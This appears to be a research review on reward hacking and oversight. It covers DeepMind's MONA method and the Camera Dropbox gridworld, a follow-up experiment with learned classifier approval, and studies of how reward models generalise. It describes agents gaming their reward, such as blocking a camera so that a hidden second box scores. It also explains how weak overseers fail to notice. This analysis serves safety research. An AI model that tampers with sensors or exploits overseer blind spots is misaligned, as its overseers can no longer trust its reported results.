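The second term gives the agent a reason to tamper with a sensor at step 3 if this brings in more reward at step 20. MONA drops that term and puts the overseer's judgement in its place, so the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the environment, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer at the time. Versions between MONA and ordinary training use a horizon of h steps, where the agent maximises the rewards of the next h steps plus the approval it gets at the end of them. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary training.

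The method removes only the incentive to prepare for later rewards. The team proves that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the approval it receives. It will therefore still learn to take an action that the overseer overrates, like action C in the three-action example.

### Camera Dropbox

The grid has four rows and four columns. It contains two boxes, and there is a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The developer wants one box in the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps. The agent earns 1 for each box that goes in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

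The agent can earn more by cheating. It pushes one box onto the bottom row to block the camera's view, then pushes the other down the left-hand column into the hole. The camera doesn't detect this, so the episode continues and the agent pushes the blocking box in too. An honest solution that takes 8 steps earns 0.92, while a hack that takes 20 steps earns 1.80. A true score, which the agent never saw, gives +1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for the second, so the same hack scores −0.20.

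The team computed the approval by finding the best policy under the true score and working out how much it would go on to score from each situation. If one move leaves this policy 7 steps from the hole and another, which blocks the camera, leaves it 10 steps away, the first gets an approval of 0.93 and the second 0.90. The blocking move gets less approval simply because it is a detour, and a one-step agent never learns that the detour would bring more reward later.

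The method should work with approval this accurate. *MONA* includes a proof that the agent earns at least as much as an expert when the approval for an action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. The agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards, and at every step this is at least as good as the expert's own choice. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. In Camera Dropbox, the visible rewards and the true score agree until the second box, so good results with oracle approval mainly confirm that the training works.

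MONA doesn't stop an agent from finishing a hack that is one step from completion, though. Suppose one box is already in the hole, unseen, and the other is a single push away. The last push earns 1 immediately, and no approval for another move can match that, because the true score offers nothing more to gain. MONA therefore has to prevent the early steps of the hack. The team acknowledges that an agent may set up a hack by accident and then need only a few steps to exploit it.

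### Noisy approval

To imitate a poor overseer, the team added random errors to the approval. In the noisiest case they describe, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9. In the example above, the approval for a good move and a detour differs by only 0.03, so errors of that size would hide the difference.

With a horizon of one step, the agent failed more often when approval was noisier. A longer horizon helped because the agent could then plan towards the real reward for the first box. Even with large errors in the approval, the team could find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking, but at still longer horizons it learned to block the camera. A developer with a worse overseer therefore needs a longer horizon, which makes hacking more likely. The team could see where hacking began because they already knew what the hack looked like.

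The safe range of horizons also depends on how difficult the hack is. In a modified grid with four semi-translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who doesn't know how complicated the possible hacks are would have to choose a short horizon to be safe, which requires better approval.

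With the approval removed entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than it did with the noisiest approval. Very poor approval can therefore be less safe than none. A low rate of hacking is also weak evidence of a good overseer, since an agent can achieve it with no overseer.

These experiments used value iteration, which directly calculates the best action in every situation. The team also trained neural networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in which the agent learns from its own attempts. On average over ten runs with oracle approval, MONA converged on the intended behaviour, while ordinary training converged on the hack. In another test, the agent started with a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced this policy with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch.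 This shows that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### From predicted to observed outcomes

Approval can fail through random errors, but an overseer may also predict the rewards too well without noticing how the agent will get them. The paper lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to Camera Dropbox.

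| Source of approval | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | A person approves a move that would help them push in one box |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | A person approves a promising move without planning the rest |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | Traders in a prediction market bet on the final reward, and some notice that a blocked camera raises it |
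| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | A person plays on from the move, and the reward they get becomes the approval |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent plays on and gets credit for both boxes |
| The overseer uses the real final reward | The result is the same as ordinary training |

Approval further down the list depends more on what happens after the action. The team expects this to raise the visible reward and lower safety. They tested the fourth kind only on another task, where a fixed copy of a model finished the work and the hacking returned despite one-step training. In Camera Dropbox, they varied the horizon and the noise. The hacking at long horizons is consistent with their expectation, but it is indirect evidence about the approval because a longer horizon also lets later rewards influence the agent.

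Suppose the approval for each move were the maximum visible reward that the agent could still collect after it. The hack is worth about twice as much as the honest solution, so the moves that lead to it fastest would get the highest approval. A one-step agent would follow them and block the camera, so its short horizon would give no protection against the hack.

In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers behind the method, said the team had no general answer to how one should construct approval. Filan pointed out that an overseer is safe if it doesn't foresee the extra reward, or if it foresees both the reward and the cheating behind it. The danger arises when the overseer correctly predicts a good result but misses the cheating. Lindner agreed, though he thought this case less likely than the other two, at least when a person imagines the consequences. He accepted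 that it could happen with a prediction market.

A model trained to predict final rewards could easily end up in this middle position. If its training examples include successful hacks with high rewards, it can learn that a blocked camera predicts high reward without representing what the developer wanted. An approval model needs labels that reflect what the developer wanted, and the 2026 experiment provided some of that information by labelling the hack.

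### Two classifiers in place of the oracle

The 2026 experiment extended the team's public code. The researcher took samples from trajectories, each consisting of a time step, a state and an action, and used them to train two logistic classifiers. A logistic classifier adds up weighted features of its input and turns the total into a probability. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of reward hacking. The agent's reward from the overseer was the difference:

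r_A = p(intended) − p(hacking)

The training sets had 512 or 2,048 samples. The researcher tried horizons of 1 and 4 steps and several ways of calibrating the probabilities. The agents were trained with PPO for 768 to 3,072 steps.

Calibration can change the order of the actions here because they are ranked by the difference between two scores, which depends on the scale of each. If they were ranked by a single score, rescaling it would leave the order unchanged. Suppose the classifiers give one move 0.60 for intended behaviour and 0.30 for hacking, and another 0.45 and 0.10. The differences are 0.30 and 0.35, so the second move ranks higher. If calibration halves the hacking probabilities, the differences become 0.45 and 0.40, and the first move ranks higher.

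The main results were as follows.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Neither | PPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 88.1% | at most 3,072 |

The researcher took the first two rows from data the DeepMind team released, without retraining those agents. The 88.1% in the last row is 100% minus the other two rates.

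### An agent that rarely succeeds

The researcher suggests that the agent in the last row may simply have learned too little to hack, so its result may not mean that learned approval is safe but makes the agent less capable. The amount of training supports this explanation. At 50 steps per episode, 3,072 steps are about 61 full episodes and 768 steps are about 15. The agents in the other two rows had at least 300 times as much training.

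The scores also suggest that the best learned-approval agent succeeded more by wandering than by following a learned route to the hole. Its average true return was −0.363. If the researcher kept the original step penalty and time limit, an episode in which no box reaches the hole scores −0.50, and the successful episodes must have taken about 35 steps each to produce that average. A competent agent on a 4 × 4 grid needs around ten.

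A wandering agent would almost never hack. If it gets a box into the hole in 12% of episodes, and a second box is equally likely and independent, it would get both in about 1.4%. The camera also has to be blocked at the right moment, so hacks would be rarer still. Even at a true rate of 1%, a test of 100 episodes would show no hacks 37% of the time. This calculation is rough, but it shows that we should expect about zero hacks from an agent that has learned nothing.

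Most settings also had only one run, and PPO results can vary considerably between runs because it starts from random weights and learns from random attempts. Picking the best of many single runs tends to overstate how well that setting works, so a repeat of the 11.9% run could easily do worse. The researcher notes that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or hacking, but saw neither in the limited training done.

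### What the classifiers could have learned

More training may not be enough, because the classifiers may be too simple. For a one-step agent, the best move in the current state has to get the highest approval. A basic logistic classifier adds separate contributions from the time, the state and the action to get a score. Moving left therefore changes the score by the same amount wherever the boxes are, so the classifier ranks the moves in the same order in every state. Subtracting one classifier from another allows the order to vary a little, but pushing a box around a corner requires moving left in some states and down in others. Unless the researcher added features that combine state and action, no amount of data would let these classifiers represent good approval. The theoretical guarantees assume that the model can represent the true reward, which may not hold here.

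The data also covered only a minority of the possible cases. An agent and two identical boxes can occupy 16 squares in 1,680 ways, which with four possible moves gives 6,720 state-action pairs. Even if every sample were different, 512 samples would cover 8% of these pairs and 2,048 would cover 30%. The classifiers must therefore generalise to most of the pairs. The researcher did not test them on off-distribution data, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well they generalise.

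The second classifier has a different problem. Training it requires examples that someone already knows are hacks, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognise. Training with the first classifier alone would better test whether it does. If hacking appeared only in that setup, it would mean that the labelled hacks had been preventing it.

### Separating a sound overseer from a weak signal

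The quickest check requires no PPO training. For each of the 1,680 arrangements, a computer can add each move's immediate reward to its learned approval and pick the move with the highest total. This gives the policy that one-step training is meant to produce, and the researcher could then run it from every starting position. If it pushes in one box and stops, the overseer is sound and the short training caused the failures. If it goes in circles, longer training with the same approval won't help. If it blocks the camera and collects both boxes, the learned approval is unsafe, and the table shows 0% only because the trained agent was too unskilled to exploit it.

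Comparing the PPO agent trained on learned approval with three other agents would also help. The first could train with oracle approval for the same 3,072 steps. If it also reaches only about 12%, the original result can't be used to judge the quality of the classifiers. The second could receive the learned scores in scrambled order, and the third could have no training. If these two do as well as the agent trained on learned approval, that agent learned nothing from the classifiers.

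The test that starts from a hacking policy is especially useful because that agent can already move boxes and block the camera. A sound overseer should reduce its hacking and increase its intended behaviour. An approval signal too weak to teach anything would leave the agent hacking, and a misleading one might stop the hacking by making the agent incompetent at everything. The DeepMind team ran this test only with oracle approval.

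The researcher should also measure the classifiers' accuracy on states that the trained agent visits. Held-out samples from the original trajectories don't measure this, since training moves the agent into different states. Value iteration can supply the correct approval for each visited state, and the researcher should then report how often the move the overseer rates highest is among the best moves. A pooled AUROC could mislead here too, since the classifiers might distinguish the late stages of a hack from ordinary play but not a good move from a bad one in the same state.

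Accuracy on visited states isn't enough if the agent fails at nearly everything, because it will rarely come close to a hack. The test set also needs states from agents that hack competently. A box can block the camera from any of three squares on the bottom row. To measure coverage, the researcher could train the hacking classifier on trajectories that use two of those squares and test it on trajectories that use the third. A high hacking score on the third square would show that the classifier had learned something more general than the two positions in its training data.

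## Simulated worlds in which researchers varied where the labels came from

Camera Dropbox used one pool of labelled samples. In other experiments, researchers vary which situations get labels and compare the resulting agents. They know the true reward and change little besides the labels, so a difference between two agents is good evidence that the labels caused it. In most of these experiments, the differences seem to arise because an agent, as it learns, moves into situations that the early labels didn't cover, where the overseer can only extrapolate.

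### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. A person compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the model's scores. For the Atari games, they collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent and about 5,000 more while the agent learned. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, halving the rate by 5 million frames.

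They also tried collecting all the labels before the agent started learning. A program that knew the true score supplied 5,000 comparisons, almost as many as before, but the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's situations change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early labels captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so its clips probably taught the reward model plenty about losing points but very little about winning them.

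In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) attributed part of the problem to exploration. Random play reaches few situations, so people end up comparing clips that hardly differ. Adding recordings of human play widened the range of situations. Agents made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Across the nine games, the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they hurt performance in Enduro, where the human expert played relatively poorly.

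### Labels on imagined behaviour

When labels are collected during training, the agent has to enter dangerous situations before anyone can label them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this with ReQueST, a method in which a user labels trajectories that never happened. ReQueST first trains a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses it to construct four kinds of trajectory: those on which several reward models disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

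One test took place in a square with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it started in the upper right and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Reward models that learned only from states the agent had visited recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never fell in. ReQueST also corrected an error the reward model had learned from a few demonstrations, which was to predict high reward for moving up and to the right even beyond the goal. Its queries included the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, so they went straight to that area and were labelled.

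But Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check, and it suits their method unusually well. ReQueST could get labels for any position in the square, including ones the agent couldn't reach in a single move, and a program gave perfect labels. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it generated only realistic trajectories, partly because people find unrealistic ones hard to judge. On the square, when the agent started the test where it had started training, labels on real behaviour worked as well as ReQueST or better.

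Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same idea with human contractors and a three-dimensional arena in which an agent collects apples near a cliff edge. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and there were 3 to 20 times fewer falls than with standard reinforcement learning. Contractors had most of the remaining falls while exploring the arena to provide data for the world model.

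### Fresh agents on old reward models

When labels arrive throughout training, the reward model and the agent develop together. Good behaviour by that agent doesn't prove that the reward model is sound, because the model's errors may lie in places the agent never visits. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for such errors by freezing the reward model and using it to train a new agent from random weights. Ibarz and colleagues had done the same on a small scale.

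McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run forward. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds, from 20,000 steps to 160,000. For each setting they trained ten reward models, and five fresh agents on each. More practice made the original agents better but the fresh agents worse. An agent that practises more between rounds soon runs well, so nearly all of its labelled clips show good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model then learns to rank good runs but can't guide an untrained agent, which mostly falls over.

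Fresh labels can therefore leave out an agent's clumsy early behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward models on only the latest 3,000 labels, which keeps a model up to date with its agent but discards people's judgements of earlier play.

In a second test, an agent in a 20 × 20 grid earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the other room had few labels, and single reward models sometimes gave high scores to states in it. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing, much less than the originals. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The five models tended to make different mistakes in the room with few labels, so averaging lowered the mistaken high scores. The original agents performed about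 the same with one model or five, so the difference showed only in the fresh agents.

Longer practice did not hurt the fresh agents in a simpler 10 × 10 grid. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same test on reward functions that people had corrected with feedback. In simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, fresh agents did nearly as well as possible. But in glucose monitoring, they got worse when they trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair had, so a reward model that passes a retraining test may still fail with more training.

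### Features that accompany success

A lack of bad examples can't explain every failure. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, deliberately collected behaviour of every quality. They took an expert agent and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions with random ones. From 324 such trajectories they formed all 52,326 possible pairs and labelled them with the true reward. The reward models then predicted preferences between new trajectories, generated in the same way, with high accuracy. The agents trained on them mostly failed:

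| Task for a simulated robot arm | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Undertraining can't explain the failures here, although it makes the Camera Dropbox result hard to interpret. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing agent than for the expert. On the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 and the expert 3.4, so the agent had succeeded by the reward model's measure.

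Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that a reward model predicts preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent maximises it. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance is negative behind the head, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the person. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward states, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. It reached speeds absent from the training data, even though those data ranged from expert to random behaviour.

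When the training data grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons of the same kind, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1%. In one comparison, a larger network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited (0.71 against 0.60). High accuracy on held-out data from the same source is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model will behave once an agent is maximising it.

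HalfCheetah was an exception. Tien and colleagues found that with 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward no longer favoured the worse agent. They attributed this to the simple true reward, which depends mainly on forward speed. McKinney and colleagues got bad reward models for almost the same robot from data concentrated on good running. The contrast fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, although the two teams also used different numbers of labels.

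### Rewards that only some states reveal

In all these experiments the labelled region shifted with the agent or the sampling method, but a monitored Markov decision process fixes that region in advance. At each step the environment produces a reward, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. If the monitor is off, the agent gets no number. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

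In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a neural network on the visible rewards and used its predictions everywhere, including where the monitor was off. Their agent is a robot that waters plants in a 10 × 10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Plants dry out at random, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

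In the first version, the robot could choose at each step whether to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped doing so and came close to the best possible return. Two simpler methods did worse. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot kept choosing to see its reward. When they discarded steps with unseen rewards, it took the penalty whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned only from steps where it saw the reward.

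Mohammedalamen and Bowling next made the rewards visible only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function that fits the visible rewards. For all the robot can tell, watering plants on the right might be harmful. The reward model nevertheless extrapolated correctly, and the robot watered plants on both sides. The model's mean squared error where rewards were hidden was 1.004 times its error where they were visible, so it was about equally accurate on both sides. This is the favourable case from the theory of missing data, in which the model's assumptions happen to carry over. The plants looked the same on both sides, and the robot saw the room from its own position, so little distinguished the two halves.

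The researchers then added four cacti to the right half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1 that the robot never observes. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network received each object as a three-digit code: 110 for a plant, 011 for a cactus and 000 for bare floor. Its labels covered only plants and floor, so a rule such as "water anything whose middle digit is 1" would fit them perfectly. The error ratio rose above 2 billion, but that figure exaggerates the change. If the error on cacti stays at 0.3 while the error on labelled states falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, the ratio rises from 100 to 1,000 even though the robot treats cacti the same way.

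This network had only the codes and, like the other reward models in these simulated worlds, started from random weights. The experiments therefore don't show whether overseers built on pretrained language models, which may already encode the fact that cacti need little water, fail in the same way.

### Caution with unfamiliar plants

In the last version, the botanical garden, the labelled half contained both plants and cacti, and the unlabelled half also had new plants with codes that never appeared in training. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same kind of data, starting each from different random weights. The models' outputs mostly agreed for familiar plants and cacti and differed more for the new plants.

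To build in caution where the models disagreed, they drew ten models at a time and averaged the k lowest predictions for each action, then averaged the results over 50 draws. Setting k = 10 averages all ten predictions, while k = 1 uses only the lowest. The table gives the number of waterings per episode in the unlabelled half, averaged over 30 runs.

| Reward used | Ordinary plants | New plant 100 | New plant 111 |
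|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.13 | 4.01 | 0.10 |
| All 10 of 10 | 5.45 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Lowest 5 of 10 | 4.83 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Lowest 1 of 10 | 4.77 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The robot with one model watered plant 100 about as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest the network treated it as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's.

The most cautious robot watered plant 100 about a fifth as often as the robot that used a single model. Averaging, before any pessimism, accounted for roughly 85% of that reduction, though the single-model figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). Compared with the plain average, pessimism cut the watering of plant 100 by a further 39% and of ordinary plants by 12%. If the new plant does need water, the cautious robot lets it dry out, which is the usual drawback of pessimistic estimates.

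### What each remedy costs

Fresh labels take human time for as long as the agent keeps learning. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Labelling was this fast because a person could judge a pair of clips in three to five seconds. Judging two attempts to fix a software bug takes far longer. Choosing the comparisons on which reward models disagree doesn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed. It made results worse on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random.

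Fresh labels may also fail to correct a misidentified reward. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old data, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The agent still performed badly. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that the Pong result may not apply everywhere.

With imagined states, the agent doesn't have to experience the danger, but most of the human effort goes into training the world model. Rahtz and colleagues needed 160 person-hours of exploration to train theirs and only 10 person-hours of reward labels. A world model can serve many tasks, which spreads that effort across them. But people can't label a danger that the world model is unable to represent, and they still have to recognise the dangers that appear in the imagined states.

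Caution requires no extra labels, but it can take more computing time. Training the 500 reward models took 83 hours on a fifth of a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours for an agent in the simpler rooms. McKinney and colleagues got a clear benefit from averaging just five reward models. Tien and colleagues tried a cruder form of caution, subtracting a penalty based on a second network's estimate of how far the agent had strayed from the training data. The agent found behaviour that scored well on both networks and did even worse on the true reward.

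An ensemble also helps only where its members disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling used theirs in the botanical garden, where every reward model had already learned from labelled cacti that some plants should stay dry. In the earlier room, no label showed that watering a dry plant could be wrong, so 500 models might well have all predicted that the cacti needed water.

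## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar questions and answers

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model, unlike the reward models in the simulated worlds. The simplest test of how it handles unfamiliar behaviour uses one question and one answer. The question is the situation and the answer is the only action, so a researcher can change one without the other. Changing the questions is called a prompt shift, and changing the answers is called a response shift.

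### Translated texts and translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the effects of unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers separately, using a reward model that chose the better of two summaries of an English text. They kept the model fixed and machine-translated the text, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. They measured how often the model still chose the summary that people had preferred. They also measured its calibration error, using the difference between its scores for the two summaries to calculate its confidence in each choice.

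| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Text only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, and unfamiliar texts reduced it by only 2.0. Translation may account for some of the 6.6-point loss, because it can make a small difference in quality between two summaries harder to detect.

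In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even completely random texts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the model judged summaries largely by their own features, such as fluency, and only slightly by whether they matched the text. Its robustness to unfamiliar prompts may therefore be a weakness.

When LeVine and colleagues garbled the summaries slightly with random words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy garbling, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on normal summaries. The scores were thus most misleading for mildly unusual answers. They don't claim that random words resemble any real shift, and they note that the human preference may no longer hold for badly garbled summaries.

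### Explicit and implicit reward models

Most reward models for text are explicit. The language model turns a question x and an answer y into a list of numbers h(x, y), called a hidden representation, and an added layer with weights u turns that list into a score. Implicit ones come from DPO, in which the policy doubles as the reward model. The two formulas are

explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit: r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

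where π₀ is again the starting policy, so an answer gets a high implicit reward if training made it more likely.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from the same three language models on the same three preference datasets. They tested each on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and training set.

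| Reward model | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

Results on the familiar data did not predict the 2.8-point difference on the unfamiliar data. The difference also mattered in further training. After two rounds of training with the reward models' scores, a small model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

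Both kinds lost more than 10 points on unfamiliar data, so the change of dataset mattered much more than the kind of reward model. Some of the datasets may simply be harder to judge, though. To allow for this, we can compare explicit reward models with different training data on the same test set. Lin and colleagues give these figures for a language model with 2 billion parameters:

| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Arena |
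|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| Arena | 54.2% | 66.2% | 74.1% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena as the model trained on Arena, but on HH-RLHF it scored 12 points lower than the model trained on HH-RLHF. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback lacks examples like those in HH-RLHF. Another is that people labelled HH-RLHF while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and their preferences may differ. The datasets also differ in size, from 22,000 comparisons in Arena to 340,000 in UltraFeedback.

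### Why wording matters more to implicit reward models

One proposed explanation for why implicit reward models are weak was that they must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Their implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one, but could not generate a single correct route. It evidently didn't need to learn to generate correct routes in order to judge them well.

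Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to a reliance on exact wording. Suppose each answer is a single word, "Yes" is ranked above "No" in the training data, and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". A language model has separate output weights for each word. If its hidden representations stay fixed, training changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" then change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal and the model does no better than chance. An explicit reward model uses the same weights for every answer, so it can score "Sure" above "Nope" if their representations resemble those of "Yes" and "No".

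The proof covers only one-word answers and fixed representations, but results can be worse with longer answers. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases of those answers. The explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to 2%, far below chance. Raising the implicit models' rewards for the original wordings during training had reversed how they ranked the paraphrases.

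Larger tests used six language models, with the same data and training objective for both kinds of reward model:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
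| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results on reworded answers fit the explanation. But explicit reward models don't always generalise better, since the implicit models did 10 points better than the explicit ones when moved from chat to maths and code. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with one small model trained on the same chat dataset, which scored 83% on reasoning problems with an explicit reward and 72% with an implicit one. It is unsettled which kind does better in a new domain. In the last row, reward models with 97% accuracy on held-out maths did no better than guessing on chat and code, which is a reason for caution about both kinds.

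### Changing the words but not the meaning

Rewording tests don't change which answer is better, so a fall in accuracy can't come from people wanting something different. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench, a widely used set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Some changes were paraphrases or typing errors, and others were stranger, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of an answer.

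In the benchmark's maths problems, every correct answer happened to put the final result in a box, and every incorrect answer put it under the heading "Answer". One change swapped the two formats, and accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, so a reward model could get part of its original score by recognising the box. The most accurate of the seven reward models that output a score directly also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who relied on the original ranking might have chosen the wrong model.

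Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on paraphrases, with a penalty for scoring an answer y differently from its paraphrase y′:

penalty = α [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ]²

The average drop in accuracy caused by the changes shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. The benefit extended to kinds of change absent from the training data. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, helped less. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original chat questions from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes, perhaps because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

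These figures are averages over many pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting a reward model as unstable on a pair if even one harmless change reverses its choice. This stricter test is more relevant when an agent can try many wordings and keep the one that scores best.

### What a benchmark average can hide

Two reward models can have nearly the same average and very different weaknesses. Lin and colleagues report these RewardBench results for explicit reward models built on the same small language model:

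| Training data | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 89.3% | 40.4% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% | 83.0% | 69.4% |

The averages differ by less than 1 point, but the model trained on UltraFeedback was close to guessing on safety. Both models were below chance on hard chat, often giving the worse answer the higher score. A developer can find such problems only by looking at each category separately, and only if the benchmark includes the relevant category. A model that does well on one benchmark may also do poorly on another. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Skywork reward model, from a widely used open series, did well on RewardBench but poorly on RM-Bench, and interprets this as overfitting to the first benchmark.

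Pairwise accuracy can also make a reward model look more useful for selection than it is. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then rewrote the question so that only one style suited it. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition calls for a short formal answer, while a workshop for teenagers calls for a casual one. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs, but no model picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the right answer has to beat three others instead of one. If the errors were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give 34% on sets of four.

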